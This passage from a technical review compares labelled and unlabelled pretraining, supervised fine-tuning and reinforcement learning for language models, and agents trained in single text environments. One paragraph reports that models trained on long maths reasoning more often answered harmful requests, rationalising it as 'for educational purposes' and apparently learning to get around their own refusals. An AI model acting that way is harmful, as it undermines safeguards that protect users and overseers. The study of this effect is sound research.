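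These tests can give conflicting results. Yue and colleagues trained models to estimate a tree's age. With 62 labelled trees, the typical error was 32 years with frozen features, 48 years after full fine-tuning, and 47 years for a network trained from scratch. With 1,250 trees, frozen features did worst, with an error of 29 years, compared with about 20 for both fine-tuning and training from scratch. The simple model on top of the frozen features had about 1,000 parameters to fit, while the full network had 12.6 million, far too many for 62 trees.

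Comparisons also need to control for how far the new task is from the old one. In *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020) started with networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They ranked thousands of other categories by how distant their meanings were from those 1,000, and split them into five sets of increasing distance. They then trained a classifier on the networks' features for each set to measure how quickly the features became less useful as the distance grew.

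### Progress on photographs

In 2020, pretraining on labels still had a clear advantage on many tasks. In *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (2020), labelled pretraining had the best score on seven of ten image collections. In recognising types of aircraft, the labelled network scored 68.9, while five early self-supervised methods scored between 38 and 50. The gap was much smaller for flowers, where the labelled network scored 97 and the best of those five scored 94.

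*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) had already suggested that labels could also do harm. A loss is the number that training tries to reduce. The paper reported that losses which improved accuracy on the labelled task gave features that transferred worse. This might happen because a network that has to tell dogs from cats can treat all dogs alike without losing accuracy, and a loss that encourages this more strongly may remove the differences between breeds that a later task needs.

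By 2025 the best models pretrained without labels had caught up with those pretrained on labels at recognising whole pictures, and were ahead on tasks that need detail. DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters and learned mainly from 1.7 billion pictures. With its weights frozen, it scored 66.1 on COCO, a standard test of finding objects, and 63.0 on ADE20K, which measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones. Both scores beat those of specialised systems whose developers had fine-tuned the whole network. Training the final detection and segmentation stages still required labelled pictures. *UltraBench 2* (September 2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images, still included DINOv3 as a strong general-purpose baseline.

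One set of features did not serve every task automatically. As Siméoni and colleagues trained for longer, classification kept improving, but after about 200,000 steps segmentation got worse, and it eventually fell below its early level. Features of different patches were becoming too alike. The remedy was to compare the similarities between all pairs of patches with those from an earlier version of the model, and to penalise the difference:

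L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²,

where each row of X_S holds the student's features for one patch and each row of X_G holds the earlier model's. The features can change as long as their pattern of similarities stays about the same. Segmentation recovered within 10,000 steps, with little effect on classification. This trade-off between tasks was a fault of the method, and it largely disappeared once somebody found a fix.

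DINOv3 and its rivals were trained on different pictures, so DINOv3's lead might come from better data. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, removed that difference by training some models on 2 billion web pictures with captions and others on the same pictures without them. Captions are looser supervision than category labels, but they still contain human descriptions. The researchers then attached each frozen vision model to a language model, trained the combination to answer questions about pictures, and tested it on 16 sets of questions.

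At 2 billion parameters, captions raised the average score from 50.8 to 53.0. But the caption-trained models mostly stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters, while the models trained without captions kept improving and had the higher average from 5 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues' largest model averaged 55.2 after seeing 8 billion pictures. SigLIP 2, a caption-trained model from outside the experiment, averaged 56.3 at the same picture size, but had seen 45 billion pictures. This is good evidence that large vision models can do without captions, at least when someone supplies question-and-answer examples later.

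### What decides the result

Pretraining on labels often still helps with molecules. *RoFt-Mol* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned existing models pretrained either on unlabelled molecules or on labels such as toxicity, solubility and quantum properties. The errors below are after full fine-tuning, on test molecules whose core structures differ from those in the training examples.

| New task | 50 examples, unlabelled pretraining | 50 examples, labelled pretraining | All examples, unlabelled pretraining | All examples, labelled pretraining |
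|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility in water | 1.70 | 1.35 | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| Solar-cell efficiency | 2.36 | 2.00 | 1.38 | 1.42 |

The pretraining labels included a measure related to solubility, and labelled pretraining helped with solubility however many examples the new task had. None of the labels directly covered solar-cell efficiency, where labelled pretraining helped when examples were scarce but did slightly worse with the full training set. Liu and colleagues report that, in general, labelled pretraining usually does better when the new task has few examples, even if the labels are not closely related to it, but needs closely related labels to do better when there are many.

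The pattern has exceptions. Across four tasks of predicting a quantity and three ways of choosing the test molecules, labelled pretraining gave the smaller error in 11 of 12 comparisons with 50 examples. On five sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a molecule gets into the brain, the result depended on how the test molecules were chosen. On molecules with unfamiliar core structures, labelled pretraining averaged 63.7 and pretraining without labels averaged 59.5, where guessing scores 50. The two were about level on randomly chosen molecules, and labelled pretraining was slightly behind on molecules larger than those in training. The models also differed in design and training data, so labels may not account for the whole difference.

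Results on forest scans were nearly the opposite. Yue and colleagues pretrained one network on unlabelled laser scans, and others of the same design on the labels for a single task. They then froze each network and tested it on the remaining tasks. The table also shows results for whole networks trained on all the labels for the task, either from scratch or starting from the unlabelled pretraining.

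| Task | Frozen, unlabelled pretraining | Frozen, best pretraining on another task's labels | Whole network, from scratch | Whole network, after unlabelled pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling wood, leaf and ground apart (overlap, %) | 84.2 | 82.2 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| Separating individual trees (precision, %) | 38.7 | 24.6 | 61.3 | 60.6 |
| Naming the species (accuracy, %) | 72.8 | 70.9 | 86.1 | 86.4 |
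| Estimating age (error, years) | 29.1 | 30.6 | 19.3 | 19.7 |

Unlabelled pretraining produced the best frozen features for all four tasks. Labels from another task helped more only when there were few examples for telling wood, leaf and ground apart. In that case, features learned from species or age labels did better.

The forest and molecule results may differ mainly because the molecule labels were more varied. The labelled molecule models learned many properties together, while each labelled forest model learned one task, a case where Tripuraneni and colleagues' diversity measure is low. The forest comparison also used far more unlabelled data than labelled data. The unlabelled scans covered about 160 square kilometres and contained 33 billion points, whereas the largest labelled training set for a single task had about 14,000 trees. The comparison therefore shows whether the available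 labels or the far larger supply of unlabelled scans works better in practice, but it doesn't measure how useful labels would be if both were equally plentiful.

The table also shows that unlabelled pretraining made little difference once the whole network could learn from all the labels for a task. Frozen features were much worse than training from scratch on every task except telling wood, leaf and ground apart. The main benefit of pretraining was that it reduced the need for labels. With 5 per cent of the training data for the wood, leaf and ground task, a network trained from scratch scored 57.9. Simply giving each piece of a new scan the label of the labelled pieces with the most similar frozen features scored 68.5.

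For some tasks, pretraining without labels can save few labels. Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, tested seven self-supervised methods on sequences of measurements, such as electricity use over time. They included no models pretrained on labels, so their results show only whether unlabelled pretraining is better than none. They tested classification on nine datasets, which gave 63 pairings of method and dataset. After full fine-tuning, the pretrained network beat one trained from scratch in 42 of the 63 pairings. With frozen features, it beat a frozen network with random weights in only 29.

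In forecasting, fine-tuned networks beat those trained from scratch in 3 of 35 pairings, plausibly because forecasting doesn't need hand-written labels. The later part of each sequence serves as the target, so a network trained from scratch already has plenty of targets to learn from. Pretraining was far more useful for detecting anomalies. Frozen pretrained features beat random ones in 33 of 35 pairings on a measure that counts whole events, but in 19 of 35 on two other measures.

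The amount of pretraining data matters too, but it has to be the right kind of data. When Fan and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet-1K instead of their web pictures, larger models were no better than smaller ones. The web pictures were both more varied and far more numerous, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Major and colleagues increased their data from 680,000 sequences to 2.5 million by adding artificial ones, but performance did not improve.

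Developers can also use both kinds of training at once. Munia and colleagues compared the usual order, unlabelled pretraining followed by labelled training, with a single stage that adds the two losses together. The combined method was often better when labels were scarce, and the usual order was more reliable in several specialised fields. Some of the combined method's advantage may come from adjusting its whole network to the labels, because in many tests of the usual order they froze the pretrained network before the labelled stage.

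### Human choices in unlabelled training

Critics can reasonably object that calling these systems "unlabelled" hides a lot of supervision, and DINOv3's data is a good test of this. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion public Instagram pictures that had passed the platform's content moderation. They used the previous model, DINOv2, to group similar pictures into clusters, then sampled evenly across the clusters to keep 1.7 billion. They also retrieved pictures resembling those in datasets they considered relevant to common tasks, and added some public research datasets. One training batch in ten consisted only of pictures from ImageNet-1K. The model never saw ImageNet's labels, but people had collected those pictures to illustrate its categories.

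To measure the effect, Siméoni and colleagues trained a model on each version of the data for a fifth of the usual number of steps:

| Pretraining data | ImageNet-1K categories | Plant and animal species | Finding pictures of the same Paris landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pictures | 84.8 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustering only | 85.4 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieval only | 86.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Full mixture | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

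Choosing the pictures raised scores by 17 points on species and almost 23 on landmarks. Clustering alone, which does not require anyone to choose example datasets, produced two thirds of the gain on species and nearly all of the gain on landmarks. Software can therefore do much of the curation, although people had to design that software and DINOv2 had itself learned from curated data. Training on the raw pictures also gave a score within three points of the best on ImageNet. People did a great deal of steering, as the objection holds, but most of the ability to recognise ImageNet categories did not depend on it.

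Choosing which pictures to train on can improve a model's performance on a particular skill more than adding captions does. Fan and colleagues used a model that had learned from both pictures and text to find the 1.3 per cent of their web pictures that contained charts, tables or documents. They trained a 2-billion-parameter vision model on those pictures alone, without captions, repeating them to keep the total number it saw the same. This raised its score on questions about charts and text from 26.8 to 40.4, above the 36.1 of the model trained on all the pictures with captions, but lowered its score on general questions by about two points. Nobody had labelled the pictures by hand, but the researchers had chosen them to suit the skill they wanted.

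People also decide how to alter the data, and this determines what the network learns to ignore. If the two views of a picture differ in colour, for instance, the network can match them only by relying less on colour, which would prepare it poorly to judge whether fruit is ripe. Yue and colleagues randomly rescaled their scans. Since size is a clue to a tree's age, this may be one reason the frozen features estimated age so poorly.

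Alterations that suit one kind of data may not suit another. Major and colleagues found that LeJEPA, one of their seven methods, often collapsed on time series until they designed new alterations that changed rapid fluctuations but kept the slower trend. Tailoring alterations this way still takes far less work than labelling every example, because an engineer makes each choice once for a whole dataset.

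Developers still use labels to judge a model pretrained without them. They saw DINOv3's segmentation decline in tests on labelled pictures, and used those tests to help choose which earlier model to use in the fix. Yue and colleagues compared alternatives on labelled data and found that keeping only the first two or three of the pretrained network's five stages was best for some tasks. Such tests need far fewer labels than training would, but a developer without any labelled tests could easily have kept a worse model.

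Finally, a network trained only on pictures does not learn the names of what they show. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their models cannot do zero-shot classification by themselves, whereas a caption-trained model can compare a new picture with the written names of categories it was never specifically trained to recognise. To sort pictures into new categories with a model trained without labels, a user must supply some labelled examples or connect it to a model that has learned from text.

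## Demonstrations compared with rewards in training language models

Pretraining on unlabelled text doesn't teach a language model to answer questions reliably, so developers usually train it further and can choose how closely to supervise it. SFT gives the model a complete answer to imitate, while RL gives it only a reward for its own answer. A demonstration of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) provides 1,000 training targets, while a reward that only marks an answer right or wrong provides at most one bit of information. If less supervision helps transfer, a model trained with RL should do better on unfamiliar tasks than the same model trained with SFT.

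Two experiments published in 2025 found this pattern. Later work traced much of the difference to the demonstrations the researchers used, rather than to SFT itself.

### How a verdict changes a model

Most of these experiments use a form of RL called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a verifier gives each one a reward r, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

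Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model makes 8 rollouts on a maths problem and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each incorrect one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Training makes every token in the two correct rollouts more likely and every token in the other six less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If only one rollout had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so rare successes get more weight. If all eight had been correct or all eight incorrect, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. GRPO also limits how far one update can change a token's probability and still improve the training objective.

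This is a crude signal. A correct rollout may contain a mistaken step, and training reinforces that step as strongly as the others.

SFT instead minimises the sum of −log p over the tokens of a demonstration, where p is the probability the model gave each token. The lower p is, the more strongly training pushes the model to change. A demonstration in an unfamiliar style can therefore change a model considerably, even if the model could already solve the problem in its own way.

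### Rewards seemed to transfer better

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and pictures, on two tasks. In the first, a card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-domain test, as the prompt explained. In the second, the model had to follow directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use commands such as "left". The researchers also tested it on cards of a different colour and in different cities.

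They gave the model some SFT first, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using equal amounts of computation. The scores are percentages.

| Out-of-domain test | Starting point | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, new rule, cards as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, new rule, cards as pictures | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, new commands, text (accuracy per step) | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
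| Navigation, new commands, pictures (accuracy per step) | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card game, new card colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

RL improved all six scores and SFT lowered all six. But the tests were close variants of the training tasks, and under the new card rule the RL model still failed about 85 per cent of the time. RL also depended on the initial SFT. When Chu and colleagues skipped it in the card game, every run failed because the model produced rambling output from which the verifier could not extract an answer to reward.

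More feedback helped RL transfer. When the model could try a hand up to ten times, with the verifier's comments after each attempt, its score under the new rule rose by 6 points. With a single attempt and the same total computation, it rose by half a point. This doesn't fit well with the idea that RL transfers because it involves less supervision.

A second experiment tested transfer from maths to other subjects. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba, on about 47,000 maths problems. For SFT, they used written reasoning from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only solutions with the right final answer. For RL, they used GRPO on the same problems with only the final answers.

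| Average score on four tests each | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning: science, medicine, coding, planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper reports 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.) SFT did transfer to other kinds of reasoning on average, although the model's coding score fell from 29.7 to 21.9. The large difference was on everyday tasks, where SFT cut the model's score by more than half. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 20 existing models, though those models also differed in size, design and training data.

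### Staying close to the starting model

The leading explanation is that RL changes a model less because it trains the model on its own answers. Suppose a model gets a question wrong 60 per cent of the time, solves it with algebra 30 per cent of the time and solves it with a diagram 10 per cent of the time. Keeping only the correct answers, in their existing proportions, gives 75 per cent algebra and 25 per cent diagrams. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proved that this is the always-correct distribution closest to the original. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. Demonstrations that always used a diagram would also teach the model to be correct every time, but with a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.30.

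Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small language model on maths, chemistry and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. At similar scores on the new task, the models trained with RL kept far more of their earlier abilities than those trained with SFT. In a toy problem, the researchers trained a small network on handwritten digits and measured how much it forgot about pictures of clothing. The divergence between the old and new models, measured only on the digits, explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while the distance the network's weights had moved explained at most 58 per cent. In the language models, divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation.

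They also tested the explanation by changing the demonstrations. For the toy problem, they worked out the correct labels closest to what the network already produced, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model did about as well as RL. On the chemistry questions, RL worked about equally well when it learned only from correct answers, so punishing wrong answers was not the reason for its advantage.

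*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with models of up to 8 billion parameters. RL often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it made little difference in most of the paper's tests. SFT on correct answers written by the starting model still caused substantial forgetting, perhaps because those answers became outdated as the model changed. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting.

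The result had seemed to contradict theory. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that both methods reduce a divergence between the model and a target, but SFT averages over samples from the target, while RL averages over samples from the model. Averaging over the model's samples usually favours fitting one peak of the target and ignoring the others, so one might expect RL to forget more. Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves. When the model was a single curve that had to move from old knowledge to new, RL did forget slightly more, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old knowledge against 0.64 for SFT. When the model had one curve for old knowledge and another for new, SFT lost 0.12 and RL lost almost nothing, because RL could move the second curve without disturbing the first. A large language model is probably more like the second case.

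Measurements on Huan and colleagues' models fit this account. On maths problems, the RL model diverged from the original by 0.084, compared with 0.372 for one of the SFT models. On instruction-following prompts, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283. When asked to write a resignation email, an SFT model filled its reasoning with words like "Wait" and "Hmm", which it had learned to use from the maths solutions.

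Most of this evidence is about forgetting, which is only part of transfer. A model that gets no further training forgets nothing, but it doesn't improve either. Staying close to the original model can explain why RL caused less forgetting, but not why Huan and colleagues' RL model gained 21 points on reasoning outside maths.

### What better demonstrations can do

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After SFT on bare answers, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98 per cent of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, but none when the prompt renamed the four moves as numbers. When the researchers kept the renamed moves in the prompt but scored the answers by the old names, the model solved 93 per cent. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed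 in training.

Lin and colleagues addressed this by having software replace the names of the moves with random words in each training example. The model then solved 89 per cent of puzzles with numbered moves, and nobody had to write new solutions. They also tried penalising the model for moving away from its starting point during SFT. This helped with renamed moves, but less than varying the prompts did.

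Varied prompts alone did not help with harder puzzles. On a larger grid with two boxes, the model solved 9 per cent after training on varied prompts with bare answers, and 40 per cent when the demonstrations also included written reasoning. A model trained with RL solved 10 per cent. But the comparison may be unfair to RL, since another model in the study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solved only 43 per cent of the ordinary puzzles after RL. RL still gave better results in one case, when Llama had to use five cards instead of four. The written reasoning itself came from a model that the researchers had already trained with RL on the same tasks.

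*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) showed that SFT experiments like Huan and colleagues' can give a different result if training continues. After one pass through 20,480 maths problems, Qwen3-14B-Base was better at maths but worse at following instructions, much as before. Over eight passes, its scores on many other tasks fell at first, then rose above their starting level. Its answers first became much longer, full of unproductive attempts, then shortened as its scores improved.

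The quality of the demonstrations also mattered a great deal. All the trained models in this table started from Qwen3-14B-Base and went through about 20,000 examples eight times.

| Demonstrations | Maths (MATH500) | Coding | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Maths, long reasoning by a model | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
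| Same problems, only the model's final write-up | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Same problems, short human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Simple arithmetic game, long reasoning by a model | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The arithmetic game contains no science or programming, but its solutions show a model trying an approach, checking it and backtracking, which is useful in both. Smaller models benefited less from the same kind of reasoning. One with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on every test, and it kept writing long answers, as if it had copied the style of the reasoning without the method.

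After training on long maths reasoning, all three models that Ren and colleagues tested for safety were also more likely to answer harmful requests, often after justifying this in their reasoning with phrases such as "for educational purposes". Training on the final write-ups alone had a much smaller effect. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to look for ways around obstacles, including their own refusals. If so, a skill that transfers widely may also increase the oversight a model needs in use.

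Ren and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO on the same model and problems, with the same number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't conclude that SFT is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to its settings.

### Giving SFT as many answers as RL

An RL run produces many answers to each question, while SFT experiments often use only one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether this made comparisons between the two methods unfair. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,400 maths problems, sampling 8 answers to each. The model's average score on twelve tests of general reasoning rose from 33.8 to 43.8.

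They then trained fresh copies of the starting model with SFT on answers from the RL-trained model, the stronger Qwen3-14B, or both. The small datasets had one correct answer for each question the source could solve, and the large ones had about 138,000 answers, to match the number of rollouts in RL.

| Source of the answers | Small dataset | Large dataset |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
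| Mostly the RL-trained model, some from Qwen3-14B | 40.1 (a 70/30 mix) | 44.4 (a 90/10 mix) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |

With the larger dataset, SFT matched RL, and with the 90/10 mix it scored 0.6 points higher. That difference is too small to mean much, because each average has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions alone, and Hou and colleagues trained each model only once. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT and RL again scored about the same, and the best mix was 50/50.

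About 71 per cent of the answers in the large datasets were wrong. Adding them to the 39,600 correct ones still improved general reasoning, possibly because a solution with a wrong final answer can contain many good steps. The extra computation does not explain the improvement, since training repeatedly on fewer answers used a similar amount and gave worse results. Ren and colleagues, however, had found that training on 2,500 examples eight times worked better than training on 20,000 once. Perhaps a model needs more repetition to learn from another model's long reasoning than from answers close to its own.

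Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they include rarer ways of solving problems. They had a language model label the methods in each answer, which gave 138 types, from parity arguments to generating functions. A model trained on answers that used only the more common methods used rare methods successfully in 40 answers on one general test, compared with 108 for a model trained on the usual RL-generated data. They also proved that, for a one-layer network and questions with K valid methods each, SFT generalises to methods that make up at least 1/log K of the demonstrations but can fail half the time or more on those that make up less than 1/K, while RL learns all K equally. However, the proof gives RL the exact expected reward, and learning is harder in practice because a real run learns only from the answers it samples.

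RL also selects its training questions automatically. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong, so it learns only from those in between. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering SFT data to close the gap between the two methods in models that handle pictures and text. Hou and colleagues' results also support filtering, since SFT on the roughly 10,000 questions that the model had solved at least once during RL gave better general reasoning than SFT on a larger set that included questions it had never solved.

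### Learning to reason or learning to answer

Some of the apparent transfer may only be practice at giving answers in the right form. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten choices per question, where guessing would score about 10. The same model scored 63.6 on the MATH500 maths test, so its low MMLU-Pro score was probably because it often gave answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read, rather than because it knew almost nothing about the subjects.

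RL raised the MMLU-Pro score to 45.7. MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of hard puzzles) and the planning test ACPBench together account for about 80 per cent of RL's gain across the twelve tests. Five of the other nine scores changed by a point or less. If better formatting explained the whole rise on the first three tests, RL would have improved the average by only about two points instead of ten. Formatting probably doesn't explain all of the rise, but Hou and colleagues' scores can't show how much it does explain. One way to find out would be to retest the starting model with a few correctly formatted examples in the prompt.

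The same problem affects the comparison with SFT. The model trained on the small Qwen3-14B dataset scored 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, far worse than guessing, though it matched the RL model on MATH500. When SFT used one answer per question from the RL-trained model, it scored 5 points lower than RL on average, and nearly three quarters of that gap came from MMLU-Pro and a closely related test.

Earlier results may have the same weakness. About two thirds of RL's gain on Huan and colleagues' non-maths reasoning tests came from ACPBench, where the starting model scored 10.7 and every trained model scored between 65 and 70. One of their SFT models scored 2.3 on a test of spotting false statements that mostly requires yes-or-no answers, which looks more like a failure to answer than a loss of knowledge. Users would still notice the difference, because an unreadable answer is useless to them. But developers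 can often fix the form of an answer with little effort, and a model's learning the right form is much weaker evidence of generality than its learning to reason about a new subject.

### Amount of supervision or source of data

These experiments hardly varied the amount of human supervision. In Huan and colleagues' comparison, people supplied the same problems and final answers for both methods, and a model wrote the demonstrations. SFT gave the trained model much more information per answer but required little extra human work. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of the kind of training signal than about whether reducing human supervision helps or hurts transfer.

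More training signal did not by itself make transfer worse. Hou and colleagues' SFT models improved when they were trained on more answers, and Chu and colleagues' RL models improved with more feedback. The source of the answers mattered at least as much as their number. Training on 138,000 answers from the RL-trained model gave an average score 7 points higher than training on the same number from Qwen3-14B, although answer format may also explain part of the difference. Varying the wording of prompts or the methods used to solve problems helped too. The source and diversity of the data explain these results better than the amount of supervision does.

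RL still has a practical advantage for training autonomy. It produces suitable data during training, with answers in the model's own style and questions near the limit of its ability, while a developer using SFT has to arrange this separately. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, the SFT that matched RL also copied answers from a model trained with RL, so the result did not show that developers could have done without RL. For tasks like these, developers can replace worked solutions with verdicts on the model's own answers and lose little or no transfer, which counts against a trade-off between training autonomy and generality.

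That finding comes from fairly small models, mostly with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether their explanation holds for the largest ones. It also comes mostly from maths and puzzles, where a program can check the model's answer against one supplied by people. RL can have worse side effects when a model learns to act over many steps in one environment. Training without any outside answers also removes a safeguard that all of these experiments relied on.

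## Agents trained on one environment and tested on others

An agent that takes dozens of steps to finish a task also learns how its environment describes things, which commands it accepts and what happens after a mistake. Some of this knowledge is useless or misleading in other environments. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with RL in one text environment at a time and tested it in others. Their results are the most direct evidence that making an agent better at working alone in one environment can make it worse in others.

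### Better in one environment, worse in the rest

Liu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and four environments:

- WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description
- ALFWorld, a simulated house where it does chores with commands such as "open fridge"
- SciWorld, a simulated laboratory with similar commands but harder, multi-stage experiments
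- Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, with every position written out as coordinates

Nobody helped the agent during an attempt, and a program checked whether it succeeded. Each run lasted 150 training steps. In ALFWorld, each step included eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, so a run included about 19,000 attempts. The researchers ran everything three times and averaged the last four saved versions of each model.

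The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there could hardly fall. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. The "RL start" had 20 steps of RL in WebShop. The "SFT start" had SFT on expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Starting model | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
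|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL start | No further training | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| RL start | ALFWorld | 73.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| RL start | WebShop | 10.8 | 58.0 | 12.8 | – |
| RL start | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | 48.5 | – |
| SFT start | No further training | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| SFT start | ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| SFT start | WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
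| SFT start | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SFT start | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

From the RL start, training in ALFWorld raised success there by 47.2 points, while success in WebShop fell from 34.4 to 15.2 per cent. Of the 18 out-of-domain scores, 16 fell, and the other two rose by 1.5 points or less. Training in ALFWorld hurt performance in SciWorld more than training in Sokoban did, even though ALFWorld and SciWorld use much the same kind of command.

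The smaller drops, such as one from 14.1 to 12.0, may be noise, because several starting scores were below 20 per cent and the tables show no error ranges. The study also covers only one small model and four environments. But some of the losses are far too large to dismiss as noise, and an agent that succeeds at 15 per cent of its shopping tasks needs much more supervision than one that succeeds at 34 per cent.

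### Is the loss the price of the gain?

When agents started from SFT, training on ALFWorld raised their scores there by 60.6 points and lowered their scores in the other environments by an average of 6.7. Training on SciWorld raised scores there by 20.2 points and lowered the others by an average of 2.2. Both lost about one point elsewhere for every nine gained, which at first looks like a fixed ratio.

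Liu and colleagues tested this by training for longer. Doubling the Sokoban run to 300 steps raised the gain from 35.7 points to 68.4, while the average loss elsewhere rose only from 3.7 to 4.7. From the RL start, the gain rose from 36.0 to 67.9 and the average of the other two scores barely changed. Most of the harm from Sokoban therefore happened in the first half of training. On SciWorld, however, training for 240 steps instead of 150 doubled the gain to 41.8 points but also nearly doubled the average loss, to 4.0.

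Liu and colleagues' explanation is that environments preserve other abilities better when they give the agent a lot to read and require long plans. Sokoban's descriptions averaged 3,114 characters and its attempts 44 steps, whereas ALFWorld's descriptions averaged 1,572 characters and WebShop's attempts 34 steps. With only four environments, many other explanations would also fit. Attempt length is also an awkward measure of planning because every failed attempt was counted as 50 steps, so it partly reflects how often the model failed. Liu and colleagues describe this evidence as indicative rather than conclusive.

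They then changed one of the two properties directly by adding irrelevant details to what the agent read during training. An ALFWorld room might have blue walls, or a monitor showing a page from WebShop. The tasks, commands and rewards stayed the same, and each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of getting the extra text. Of the 15 out-of-domain scores, 11 were higher than without the additions, three were lower and one was the same. After ALFWorld training from the RL start, success in WebShop was 23.8 per cent with the additions and 15.2 per cent without them, which recovers nearly half the loss. But only one of the 15 scores ended above its starting level, so the method reduced losses without producing much positive transfer.

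The extra text made the descriptions both longer and more varied, so the experiment cannot show which change improved transfer. It may have been the variety, since Lin and colleagues' random renaming of Sokoban moves also kept a model from relying on fixed wording and improved transfer. Either way, software can add the text without human labeling.

Written reasoning made a bigger difference in some cases. Liu and colleagues trained a second set of agents to give each command without reasoning step by step. These agents did worse in 13 of the 17 out-of-domain comparisons. From the SFT start, the ALFWorld agent trained without reasoning succeeded in 1.0 per cent of WebShop tasks, compared with 30.5 per cent for the agent that reasoned. The Sokoban agent gained more in its own environment without reasoning (60.7 points instead of 35.7), but scored between 5 and 11 points lower in each of the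 other environments. This may be because agents that don't reason can learn shortcuts that work only in their own environment. Some of the gap may also come from the researchers switching reasoning off during the tests as well.

SFT before RL reduced losses in the environments that the SFT data covered. Training in Sokoban lowered WebShop success by 19.4 points for models that started with RL, but by only 4.3 points for those that started with SFT. Training in WebShop lowered ALFWorld success by 15.0 and 4.9 points, respectively. The pattern reversed for Sokoban, which was not in the SFT data. Training in ALFWorld or WebShop raised Sokoban scores slightly for models that started with RL, but lowered them by 4 to 5 points for those that started with SFT.

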